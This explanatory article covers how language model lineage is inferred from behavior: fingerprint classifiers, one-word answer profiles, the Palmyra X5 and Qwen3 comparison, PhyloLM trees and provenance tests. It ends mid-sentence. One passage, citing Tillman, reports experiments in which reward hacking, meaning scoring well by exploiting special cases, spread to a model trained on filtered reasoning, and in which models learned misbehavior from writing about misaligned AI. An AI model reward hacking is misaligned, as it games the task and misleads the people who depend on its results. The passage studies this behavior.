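# Measuring behavioral lineage and similarity across language model families

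## What can one language model inherit from another?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers release models in series, and a new model can inherit copied weights from an earlier one, train on text the earlier one wrote, or share only its developer and training methods. Researchers who study behavioral lineage try to recover these relations from the models' outputs. They identify models from their prose, reconstruct family trees, and compare the mistakes and preferences of different versions. Companies may use this work to check whether a rival has copied their model. It also bears on the harder question of whether a model inherits its coherence, the degree to which its choices fit one consistent ordering, from earlier models or develops it anew in training.

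### How developers make a model

Training usually begins with random weights. In pretraining, the developer runs a large amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. The resulting base model can continue any text it is given but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using demonstrations of good answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for results such as correctly solved problems. Anthropic says it pretrained its Claude Opus 4.7 model on large and varied datasets, then gave it "substantial post-training" meant to produce an effective assistant with a particular set of values.

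Two further techniques, distillation and merging, complicate the family tree. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, which may be text or, where the developer has access to them, the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next fragment of text. The student may be smaller than the teacher, have a different design and start from unrelated weights, so the two may have no weights in common. In merging, a developer combines the weights of two or more models, so the resulting model has several parents. The simplest method is to average the corresponding weights. Merging generally requires models of the same design, and it works best when they descend from one base model, because otherwise a given weight in one has no real counterpart in the other.

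### What passes from one model to the next

A model inherits the most from another when it starts from that model's weights. A developer who continues training an existing model starts with all of its capabilities and keeps those that the new training doesn't change. Two models can also share the same weights without any further training. According to Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Somebody who compared the two only on questions about computer intrusion might well think they were different models.

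The second channel is text, since a model can inherit from another by training on text the other generated, even if the two share no weights. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. That description doesn't specify which models generated the data or how much of it there was.

Developers also pass on their training recipe, which includes the selection of data, the order of the stages, the design of the rewards and, increasingly, a written specification of how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the document to write training data, including conversations, responses in line with its values and rankings of possible responses, which can be used to train future versions. The recipe and the text channel overlap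 here, because people write the document, an existing model turns it into examples, and a later model learns from them. The document itself can also leave a trace in a model. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its core values that was not in its instructions. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training.

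The last channel is public writing about models. People quote models, complain about them and write articles on their habits, and some of that writing ends up in later pretraining data. James Tillman discusses this route in *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. He cites experiments in which models learned from writing about misaligned AI that AIs behave badly, and then behaved badly themselves. Post-training removed most of the effect, but not all of it. Tillman infers that a model could also pick up what people write about "Claude" or "ChatGPT" by name. He thinks this influence might be stronger than that of text about AI in general, though post-training might weaken it a great deal. He also notes that other writers doubt that models will be influenced this way. If they are, any model trained on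 web data could come to resemble a competitor's product without anyone having copied anything.

### Why a family name does not prove descent

A new version of a language model is not necessarily built from the previous one. The developer may pretrain version 5 from fresh random weights, with a new design and new data, and keep the name because customers know it. A company can also take weights that another has published, train them further and release the result under its own brand. A shared name is therefore good evidence of a shared developer, and so of some shared methods, but weak evidence of shared weights.

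Official documents give only partial information about a model's lineage. In Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 Training Data Summary* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union market, the company entered "Not applicable" under "Model dependencies". This suggests that Opus 5 does not build on the weights of an earlier released model. But such a form need not reveal an unreleased parent, and the entry does not rule out that earlier models wrote some of the training text. In its review *Claude Opus 5*, the AI Accountability Lab found that Anthropic's summaries generally describe the training data only at a high level. Training can also differ between models that share a name. Anthropic wrote its constitution for the mainline, general-access Claude models and has specialized ones that do not fully fit it. Outsiders must therefore often infer a model's lineage from its behavior.

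### Coherence, and what it leaves out

Suppose a model is offered options A, B and C in pairs, and it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Its choices are incoherent because no ranking can reproduce them. They also don't fit any utility function, which assigns each option a number so that the model always picks the option with the higher number. A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If the model had picked A over C instead, its choices would fit the ranking A, B, C.

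Coherence in this sense does not measure what a model prefers. If one model's choices fit the ranking A, B, C and another's fit C, B, A, both are fully coherent, but they disagree on every pair. The circular model agrees with the first on two of the three pairs. A measure of preference similarity would therefore put the circular model close to the first and the reversed model as far from it as possible, whereas a measure of coherence would group the first and reversed models together and separate them from the circular one.

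The distinction matters for inheritance. An offspring that copied every one of its parent's choices would necessarily copy the parent's coherence along with them. An offspring that copied most of them might not, since reversing the single choice between A and C is enough to turn a perfect ranking into a circle. And an offspring could keep its parent's coherence while preferring entirely different things. So evidence that a preference persists from one version to the next does not yet show that coherence does. (Three options are too few for a serious test in any case: a model that chose by coin flip would produce a consistent ranking six times out of eight.)

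### Heritability is a share of variation

In everyday speech a heritable trait is simply one that parents pass on. Geneticists use the word more narrowly. In the account given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, it applies to traits that vary in a population and that are more similar in parents and offspring than in individuals picked at random. The simplest formula splits the variance of a trait across the population, $V_P$, into a part due to genes and a part due to environment:

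$$V_P = V_G + V_E, \qquad \text{heritability} = \frac{V_G}{V_P}$$

Heritability is then a number between 0 and 1. This simple sum seldom holds in real populations, because genes and environments interact and certain genes tend to occur in certain environments.

For language models, we can choose to treat the weights and training text that come from earlier models as the equivalent of genes, and everything else, including the developer's recipe, as environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that people also inherit religious beliefs and sometimes fortunes, but biologists set these aside to study what biology transmits. Like a fortune, a recipe can reach the next generation, in this case through the company. It also tends to accompany the weights, since the same developer usually owns both, which makes their effects hard to separate.

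Human genes specify five fingers on each hand, and parents pass this trait on very reliably. Yet under this definition it makes little sense to speak of the heritability of finger number, because there is almost no variation to apportion, as Discover's *Who knows heritability and what do they know* explains. Greenspan (2022), in *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence*, attributes much of the variation that does exist to accidents with power tools and machines.

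Coherence could be a trait of this kind. Suppose that ten parent models all score 0.9 on a test of coherence and transmit it perfectly, so that their ten offspring also score 0.9. The variance is then zero, so heritability is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the test has a little random error, the scores vary, but only because of that error, so heritability is zero. Now suppose that ten other parents have scores spread between 0.4 and 0.9 and transmit coherence in the same way. Heritability is now close to one, only because the parents differ more from each other.

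A heritability estimate therefore describes one population and cannot be freely applied to another, as Barry, Walker and colleagues (2022) point out about human studies in *How to estimate heritability*. A figure from a few hundred small, publicly available models might not hold for the largest commercial ones, which may all be highly coherent. Greenspan also stresses that even a very high heritability has no implications for how far a trait would change under new conditions. A week of different post-training might change a highly heritable level of coherence. A level that every model shares would have no measurable heritability, but it might still be impossible to shift.

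### Three explanations of the same resemblance

Suppose a developer's fourth and fifth models both choose coherently. The fifth may have inherited this coherence from the fourth, either by starting from its weights or by learning from text it wrote. If so, the same training applied to a less coherent parent, or to text from one, should produce a less coherent successor.

But the training recipe might produce coherence anew each time. Post-training of the kind Anthropic describes uses many conversations to push a model toward one character, set out in one document, and perhaps almost any base model would come out of it making fairly consistent choices. If so, a developer could start from random weights, use no text from earlier models, and get the same coherence, whereas changing the recipe would alter it even if the developer kept the old weights.

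The remaining possibility is convergence. Capable models may become coherent regardless of their ancestry or developer, perhaps because contradictory choices spoil long tasks, or because all developers train on much the same public text, which contains fairly stable judgments about what is better than what. If so, coherence should rise with capability even across otherwise unrelated families, and knowing a model's parents should do little to help predict its coherence once its capability is known.

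Comparing consecutive versions of a model cannot show which of these explanations is right, because developers rarely change one thing at a time. A new Claude model may at the same time learn from text by earlier models, follow a version of the same constitution and be more capable than its predecessor. The explanations are also compatible. A base model might acquire a rough ordering from shared data, and post-training might then refine it with examples that an earlier model wrote. If models converged completely, heritability could not be estimated at all, because any estimate depends on variation between them.

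### Why some behaviors may persist

Tillman gives reasons to expect that present behavior will carry over into future models by default, even though developers write their specifications for the near term (OpenAI says its own aims zero to three months ahead). He uses the term "direct inertia" for behavior that passes from one model to the next without anyone deliberately choosing it. Companies run their models on problems with checkable answers, keep the reasoning that succeeded and mix it into the successor's training data. A natural objection is that companies select this reasoning because it succeeded, not for any values it expresses, and that they can easily track and replace the smaller part of the training material that they choose for its values.

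He replies with experiments. In one, researchers prompted a model to look for ways of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting special cases instead of solving the problem. They kept only the reasoning from attempts in which the model had not cheated, and trained another model on that reasoning without the original prompt. The second model still acquired the tendency, plausibly because the reasoning contained thoughts about cheating. In another experiment, a student model trained on answers that expressed a liking for some target acquired that liking, even though other models had filtered the data for signs of it.

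Tillman uses the persona selection model to get from single tendencies to a whole character. On this hypothesis, training a model to give a certain answer teaches it to be the kind of entity that would give that answer, which changes its behavior well beyond the topic. A large body of an earlier model's reasoning would then convey what that model is like overall. The step from single tendencies to a whole character matters most for coherence, because a character transmitted whole might bring the consistency of its choices with it, while a handful of separate habits would not. It is also the most conjectural step, and the two experiments concern one tendency each.

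Institutional inertia works through people. A specification reflects a consensus among lawyers, engineers, executives and others that would be hard to rebuild. The company has fitted its training methods to it, billions of interactions have exposed most of its faults, and the people who wrote it are attached to it. Forethought also describes a scenario in which AI systems improve their successors within weeks, and overworked supervisors hold each new model to the previous specification because that seems like the safe default. Customers get used to a model's manner and build software that relies on its refusals, and the public may come to expect certain standards, such as political impartiality. None of this requires a new model to descend from an old one. A company that discarded its old weights and data but kept the specification would still show the same institutional inertia. Institutional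 inertia therefore supports the recipe explanation, while direct inertia supports inheritance.

Tillman's only suggestion about coherence is tentative. He expects easily noticed, well-defined behaviors to be simple to change, since a developer can write training data against them. Abstract attitudes, and goals "requiring some high level of coherence", could be quite difficult to change quickly from one generation to the next. This may be because such goals affect many choices, and correcting a few of those choices may leave the rest unchanged. But his suggestion is about how hard such goals would be to change, not whether the coherence they require came from a parent model, and he cites no experiment that measured it.

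## Can a model be recognized from the text it writes?

A model's behavior can reveal its lineage only if that behavior is distinctive. Researchers test this through attribution, which means trying to identify which of several candidate models wrote a given text. A behavioral fingerprint is a pattern in a model's outputs that makes attribution possible.

### Training a classifier on labeled text

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same prompts so that the topic of a text would not reveal which model wrote it. They collected 11,000 texts from each model. They used 10,000 per model to train a classifier, a separate neural network that predicts which of the models wrote a text, and tested it on the remaining 1,000 per model. If the models all wrote alike, the classifier could do no better than guess.

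The classifier correctly identified which of five commercial chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) wrote a text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. For small versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, its accuracy was 96.3% with the post-trained models and 87.3% with the base models, compared with 25% by chance.

When the researchers trained the classifier on answers to one collection of prompts and tested it on answers to another, its accuracy never fell below 88%. Accuracy fell only to 93.0% when they asked the four small post-trained models for at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text. The first token alone, often a single word, was enough for about 50% accuracy on post-trained models. But the classifier could barely distinguish texts that one model wrote under different sampling settings, which control how randomly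 it picks each token.

Models of the same family were harder to tell apart. Given text from four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier picked the right model 59.8% of the time, where chance is 25%. When it chose between only two sizes, where chance is 50%, accuracy ranged from 63.1% for the 14- and 32-billion-weight models to 85.5% for the 14- and 72-billion-weight models. The classifier distinguished the base version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model from its post-trained version 96.8% of the time, even though the post-trained version was made from the base version.

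### Where the signal lies

To find which features of a text identify the model that wrote it, Sun and colleagues removed or altered one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on the resulting text.

| What the classifier read | Five chat models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 75.4% |
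| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 44.7% |
| Chance | 20% | 25% |

Much of the signal is in the choice of words, since shuffling them lowers accuracy only slightly. A far simpler classifier, based only on how often single words and word pairs occurred, still reached 85.5% accuracy on the chat models. Its weights show which phrases helped identify each model. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude wrote "according to" and "based on". Even very common words helped, because Claude used "the" and "and" less than the others.

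For the formatting test, the researchers replaced every word with "xxx" and kept only formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points. The formatting alone still helped identify chat models, but not base models, which mostly write plain text.

The rewriting tests are harder to interpret. Another model, such as GPT-4o mini, paraphrased, translated or summarized each text. From the high accuracies, the researchers conclude that meaning matters more than exact wording. But a paraphrase or translation can keep the original's length, layout and order of points. A one-paragraph summary removes most of these, and accuracy then drops to 58.1%. That is still almost three times chance, so some of the signal is in the content of a model's text, though probably less than the paraphrase results suggest.

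Models can also be recognized from the image captions they write. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified which of four models had written a caption 99.5% of the time. In tests with three of the models, accuracy stayed above 95% after the captions were paraphrased and was still 92.9% when they were reduced to keywords. Most of this signal disappeared when image generators turned the captions into pictures. From the pictures, a classifier could identify which model had written the caption only about 50% of the time, against 33% by chance.

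### Forty one-word answers

Attribution can also work with far less text. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models 96 questions such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", usually eight times each. The models agreed surprisingly often. When asked for a tree, they answered "oak" 95% of the time, and when they could pick any word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

This might seem to make identification hopeless, but models tend to repeat their unusual answers. Claude Fable 5, for example, named gouda as a cheese eight times out of eight, while the usual answer was cheddar. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, uses these repeated departures to identify 94 of the models. Each model has a profile, which records how often it gave each answer to each question. A set of new answers then gets the following score for each candidate model $m$:

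$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_{i} \log p_m(a_i \mid q_i), \qquad p_m(a \mid q) = \frac{k + 0.1}{K + 0.1\,V}$$

The sum runs over the new answers, and $p_m(a \mid q)$ estimates how likely model $m$ is to give answer $a$ to question $q$. Here $k$ is the number of times that answer appears in the model's profile, $K is the total number of answers to that question in the profile, and $V$ is one more than the number of different answers the models gave between them. The method picks the candidate with the highest score. The added 0.1 prevents a single new answer from ruling out a candidate.

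Suppose all six answers in one model's profile are "gouda" and none of the answers in another's are. A new answer of "gouda" is then 61 times (6.1/0.1) as likely under the first profile as under the second. Few questions separate two models this sharply, but the evidence adds up across forty questions.

For each question, Parikh held out two of a model's eight answers at a time and built the profiles from the other six. Given one answer to each of forty questions drawn at random from the 96, the method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. Accuracy was 54.5% with ten questions and 98.4% with all 96.

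In a separate test, Parikh built a set of questions by adding at each step the one that most raised the probability of the true model. With two answers per question, ten questions chosen this way reached 81.1%, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. Parikh chose the questions on half of the data and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Only four questions (bird, dessert, landmark and reptile) were among the first ten both times, so there is probably no single best set.

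The fingerprints were also fairly stable. Fourteen models answered 31 of the questions again several weeks to three months later, and their favorite answers were the same on 89% of them. The other 11% may not reflect any change in the models, because when Parikh split a single day's answers into two halves, the favorites matched on only 84% of questions, though each half contained fewer answers.

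This stability is different from coherence, which requires a model's choices between pairs of options to fit one ordering. "Name a cheese" does not ask for such choices, so the answers cannot show whether a model is coherent. The test also does not measure whether a trait persists from one version to the next, because both sets of answers come from the same model.

### Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B

Writer (2025), a company that sells AI to businesses, announced Palmyra X5 as its own foundation model. According to Parikh, Writer has not named a base model for it. But of all the other models' profiles, that of Qwen3 235B Instruct (2507), an Alibaba model with public weights, best fits Palmyra X5's answers. Under that profile, the answers to an average question are about ten times as likely as under the next-best one. Palmyra X5 is also Qwen3 235B's nearest neighbor.

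Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, independently found the same pair with different tasks, such as naming a random number in each of four languages. On a scale from 0 for identical answer distributions to 1 for completely different ones, this pair was 0.141 apart. The typical distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between two different models.

Writer may have built Palmyra X5 from Qwen's weights. If so, Writer's later training changed these answers very little. Cogito v2.1, which is known to descend from a DeepSeek base model, was 0.268 from its nearest DeepSeek relative in Bruckner's test, almost twice the distance between Palmyra X5 and Qwen3.

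But training text is another possible explanation. Writer says that it trained Palmyra X5 with synthetic data, and in SiliconANGLE's *Writer announces Palmyra X5 LLM with 1M-token context window* (2025) a product director says that all of the training data was synthetic. Perhaps a Qwen model wrote it, or perhaps both models learned from a third model's text. Sun and colleagues showed that shared text can have a large effect. They trained the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT-generated dialogues. Accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance, although neither model had received weights from the other.

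The release dates do not settle whether Palmyra X5 descends from the 2507 version of Qwen3. Writer announced Palmyra X5 in April 2025, and that version of Qwen3 came out in July, so the model Writer announced cannot descend from it. However, OpenRouter's *Palmyra X5* and AWS's *Palmyra X5* both give January 21, 2026 as the release date, and both researchers reached the model through OpenRouter. Writer may have changed the weights between the two dates and kept the name.

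There is also some evidence that the two models are not identical. When Parikh tested nine services that host Qwen3 235B, all nine matched Qwen3's profile better than Palmyra X5's. Hidden text in Palmyra X5's prompt may cause the difference, since a one-line question to it used 243 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. The strictest test in the census looked for pairs of models that share more rare answers than their general habits would predict. It found no such pairs among the 5,460 tested, including Palmyra X5 and Qwen3, but Parikh warns that the test had little power to detect a single pair.

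The origin of Writer's next model, Palmyra x6, is much clearer. Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) state in *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* that Writer made it by further training the open model GLM-5.2, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. Comparing those two models would show how closely a known parent and its lightly trained offspring agree on one-word answers, but neither is among Parikh's 94 models, and the comparison would not reveal where X5 came from. Shared weights are a plausible explanation for X5's results, but being mutual nearest neighbors proves only that two models answer alike.

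### Hidden prompts and missing candidates

Other models besides Palmyra X5 also receive text their users cannot see, because a company can put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every message. To measure how system prompts affect identification, Parikh asked fourteen models 31 questions, each twice. Identification was 98% accurate without a system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant." and 86% with a prompt that told the model it was a friendly assistant named Ava. Asking each question four times raised the last two figures to 94% and 91%.

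Other instructions may interfere more with recognition. Parikh cites *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which found that one sentence about tone reduced a score for detecting copied systems from 0.978 to 0.547 on short structured outputs. Bills can reveal some hidden text. For example, a one-line question to Grok 4.7 was billed as 1,247 input tokens. But five models gave the current date without any charge for text that might have supplied it, so a normal bill does not prove that nothing was added.

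The fingerprint also changes with reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. One service that claimed to offer Kimi K2.5 looked like the older Kimi K2, but so did real K2.5 services when Parikh switched off their reasoning. The fingerprint could not show whether the service had replaced the model or just changed a setting.

When the true source is not among the candidates, these classifiers still name one, because they have no option for "none of the above". Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on texts from five models and then gave it texts from a sixth. When the sixth was Grok-2, the classifier attributed 82.8% of the texts to GPT-4o. Parikh says his method assigns an unknown model to its nearest relative, and he has not tested a way to reject all the candidates. But the nearest match may not be related by descent. Bruckner found that one Nvidia model, a documented derivative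 of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, probably because heavy post-training had overwritten its earlier behavior.

Attribution is more convincing when other evidence supports it. Of 96 services that Parikh audited, 92 matched the model they advertised. One that advertised Llama 4 Maverick matched Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st of 94 candidates. Two of three replies also gave the model's name as Gemma 4, and three test messages had exactly the same token counts as on Gemma 4. The provider maintained that it was serving Maverick but did not address the token counts. No comparable evidence exists for Palmyra X5.

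### Confusions as a clue to kinship

High accuracy shows that models differ, but they may still be related. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 both descend from the V3 base model, yet their favorite answers differed on 40 of the 96 questions in Parikh's census.

The errors are more informative, because they fall within the true model's family more often as the number of questions grows. Random errors would do so only about 7% of the time, given the sizes of the families among the 94 models. Parikh's accuracy figures imply that the share was 16% with five questions, 47% with forty, and 100% with all 96, though that last figure rests on only about six errors. More evidence rules out more candidates, and those that remain tend to be relatives of the true model.

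A relative here is a model with the same family label. Relatives may share weights, training text or only a developer's methods, and a classifier's confusion between them looks the same in each case. Classifiers also confuse models with no known descent between them. In the tests that left one model out, the classifier usually attributed texts by Claude, Gemini and Grok to GPT-4o. Those three models may have been trained on text by OpenAI's models, or GPT-4o may write in the most typical style.

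When a classifier confuses two models' texts, one model may have learned from the other, but the confusion does not show which. Sun and colleagues added Microsoft's Phi-4, whose training used a great deal of synthetic data, to their comparison. When GPT-4o was not among the classifier's options, the classifier attributed most of GPT-4o's texts to Phi-4. When Phi-4 was not an option, it attributed most of Phi-4's texts to GPT-4o or DeepSeek.

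## Can ancestry be reconstructed from behavior?

Reconstructing ancestry is harder than attribution because it means using similarities between today's models to infer past events, such as a developer starting from another company's weights. Biologists infer how living species are related in much the same way, and language model researchers have borrowed their methods.

### Prompts as genes

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) applies a technique from population genetics to language models. A gene can exist in several variants, called alleles, and two populations that separated recently tend to have the same alleles in similar proportions. Yax and colleagues treat a language model as a population, a short piece of text as a gene, and each possible continuation of the text as an allele. Sampling 32 continuations of one text from a model is like checking which allele each of 32 members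 of a population carries.

The texts came from a collection of mathematical writing and a set of programming problems, and each was cut off at a random point between the 20th and 100th character. A useful text allows some variation in how models continue it. Every model completes "May the force be with" the same way, so that text can't distinguish them. A text with endless possible continuations would make all models look unrelated.

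Models also divide text into tokens differently. One may encode "flour" as a single token and another as two tokens, "fl" and "our". Yax and colleagues therefore compare only the first four characters of each continuation, so both models' outputs are recorded as the same allele, "flou".

Let $P_1(a \mid g)$ be the share of times that model 1 continued text $g$ with $a$, and define $P_2$ in the same way for model 2. The similarity $S$ and the distance $D$ are then

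$$S = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a \mid g)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_2(a \mid g)^2}}, \qquad D = -\log S$$

Suppose that two models continue two texts in these proportions:

| Text | Continuation | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add two cups of" | flou | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "Add two cups of" | suga | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "She opened the door and" | look | 1.0 | 0.5 |
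| "She opened the door and" | walk | 0 | 0.5 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a numerator of 0.48 + 0.08 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.06. The squared proportions add up to 0.64 + 0.04 + 1 = 1.68 for model 1 and 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.02 for model 2. The similarity is therefore 1.06 divided by the square root of 1.68 × 1.02, or about 0.81, and the distance is −log 0.81, or about 0.21. Two models with identical proportions would have a similarity of 1 and a distance of 0. Two models that never gave the same continuation would have a similarity of 0 and an infinite distance.

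A text counts for more when the models answer it consistently. Model 1 always gave the same continuation for the second text, so its squares add up to 1, compared with 0.68 for the first text.

Two texts are far too few in practice, so Yax and colleagues settled on 128 texts with 32 continuations each, or 4,096 queries per model. With fewer continuations per text, related models looked as distant as unrelated ones, because two models seldom produce the same continuation when each is sampled only once.

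### From distances to a tree

Yax and colleagues used neighbor joining, a standard method in genetics, to turn the distances into a family tree. The method picks two models that are close to each other and far from the rest, joins them at a hypothetical common ancestor, treats that ancestor as a single model, and repeats until everything is connected. They tested this on five models from the Mistral family whose history is public, and the reconstructed tree branched the same way as the real one. Trees for 111 open and 45 commercial models largely grouped the models into their known families.

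Neighbor joining always produces a tree, whether or not the models have a common ancestor. The tree also has no root. The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which came first. Researchers have to get the order from release dates or other records.

Yax and colleagues also used the similarities to predict models' scores on standard benchmarks, testing each family with a predictor trained without that family's scores. They present this as a practical advantage because their method uses about a tenth as many tokens as MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. But if the similarities reflect capability across families, two equally capable models may look related when they aren't.

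LLM DNA, which Zhaomin Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the approach. It works from the meaning of whole responses and compresses each model's behavior into a short list of numbers, the model's "DNA". Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, describe this encoding as bi-Lipschitz, which means that there are positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that

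$$c\,d(m,m') \;\le\; \lVert v_m - v_{m'} \rVert \;\le\; C\,d(m,m')$$

Here $d(m,m')$ is the difference in behavior between two models, and $v_m$ and $v_{m'}$ are their DNA. Two models have similar DNA if and only if they behave alike. Zhaomin Wu and colleagues used the distances between models' DNA to build a tree of many models, mostly ones with public weights. The mathematical guarantee covers only behavior, so LLM DNA is no better than PhyloLM at separating descent from other causes of resemblance.

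### Close relatives and scattered families

If behavior preserves ancestry, a model's nearest neighbor should usually be a relative. In Bruckner's July 2026 comparison of one-word answers from 163 models, the nearest neighbor came from the model's own documented family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Seventeen of the models are labeled "other", a category that covers unrelated developers, and only about one of these matched. Among the remaining 146 models, the share is about 66%.

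Accuracy varied greatly between families. The method identified 83% of the GLM models and never misclassified another model as GLM. It identified 73% of the Qwen models, but half of the models it assigned to Qwen belonged to other families. It also placed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and InclusionAI's Ling-2.6-1T among the Qwen models. Because the method so often assigns other models to Qwen wrongly, this is only weak evidence that either model descends from Qwen.

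Whole families barely emerged. Bruckner built a tree and cut it into 19 groups to match the 19 family labels. The groups and labels had an adjusted Rand index of 0.023, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is random grouping. Bruckner attributes the low score partly to the "other" label and to families with a single member. But a family can also be scattered even though each member has a close relative nearby. For example, eight models might form four tight pairs far from one another. Each model's nearest neighbor would then be from the right family, but no sensible grouping would put all eight together. A tree built from such distances can therefore group close relatives fairly reliably even if its deeper branches are almost meaningless.

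A model's apparent position can also depend on which company hosts it. When two services hosted the same model, the median distance between their answers was 0.227, not much less than the 0.268 between Cogito v2.1 and its nearest DeepSeek relative. For Llama 3.2 3B, two services were 0.716 apart, far more than the typical distance of 0.463 between different models. One possible cause is that services compress a model's weights to save money.

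### When shared data looks like shared weights

Nearest neighbors reveal little about what kind of relationship two models have. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tried to measure how much similarity each kind of relationship produces. They gave 32 open models 250 prompts, mostly about facts, and recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens, as read from a layer near the end of the network. For each pair of models, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either, so two lists that share ten tokens have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. Because some tokens appear on almost any list, they then subtracted the overlap between the same two models' lists for mismatched prompts.

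| Relationship | Pairs of models | Overlap above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.33 |
| Same lineage group, different size | 36 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

The pairs in the top row are Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same text, the Pile. RWKV-4-Pile was also trained on the Pile, but it has a different developer and architecture. At the output layer, its overlap with the Pythia models was 0.43, the same as their overlap with one another, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models.

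Shared capability probably doesn't explain this. Two Pythia models already had an overlap of 0.25 after 0.7% of their training, when the right answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the checkable factual prompts.

Shared weights can produce a much greater similarity than shared data, but further training can reduce it to about the same level. Before subtracting the baseline, Qwen2.5-32B and its ordinary post-trained version had an overlap of 0.81, while no two Pythia models in the table exceeded 0.51. The fine-tuned models in the second row learned from text by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which probably moved them away from their bases, so their results don't show that training data leaves a stronger mark than weights.

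Wu and colleagues then tried to find the exact parents of five of these DeepSeek-R1 students among 33 candidates. The true base was always among the top two but came first only once. For two of the students, the post-trained version of the base ranked above the base itself. For a third, the closest match was another DeepSeek-R1 student that had started from a different Qwen base. When the researchers removed the true base from the candidates, a model from the same developer still came first in all five cases.

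They also report that TokenPrint separates relatives from non-relatives better than a measure modeled on PhyloLM. But that measure averages the square roots of products of probabilities instead of using the PhyloLM formula, so the comparison was not a direct test of PhyloLM.

### Resemblance along a chain of descent

In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gathered 455 small models with documented relationships, some of them three steps removed from their earliest known ancestor. On average, models were most similar to their parents, less similar to their grandparents and least similar to unrelated models. Agreement on the next token declined faster than similarity in meaning. Inheritance with gradual dilution would produce this pattern, but the comparison covered only two steps and concerned general behavior rather than coherence.

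Because a model can have several ancestors, Qiu and colleagues look for a set of them instead of a single best match. Their method takes the candidate closest to the target and tests whether it is significantly closer than the other candidates. It estimates what chance alone would produce by shuffling the distances among the candidates many times. If the closest candidate passes, the method adds it to the set and repeats the test with those that remain. It stops when the closest remaining candidate fails the test, so the set can be empty.

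This avoids a problem with checking candidates one by one. Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models as related. If an investigator runs it on 50 unrelated candidates and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. Qiu and colleagues found that, when no true parent was present, LLM DNA and other pairwise methods became less accurate as the number of candidates grew. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set returned by Qiu and colleagues' own method contained both 96% of the time and had an average size of 2.1.

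These tests may have been easier than a real investigation, where most of the candidates might be close relatives. The researchers drew the other candidates at random from models with no documented link to the target. Some could still belong to the true parent's family, and Qiu and colleagues attribute some of the method's errors to such models. The "provable" guarantee is also limited, because the proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the target. Qiu and colleagues found that grandparents are farther away than parents, so grandparents don't meet this definition, but a sibling would if it happened to be closest. The 96% is therefore an experimental result that the proof doesn't explain.

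### Families that grow more alike

So far the comparisons have mostly concerned models with public weights. In August 2026 Qiao and colleagues mapped 32 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, many of them commercial. Each model answered the same 10,000 questions from 13 public benchmarks. Another model turned every response into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. The main distance between two models $m$ and $m'$ is the average distance between their answers to the same question:

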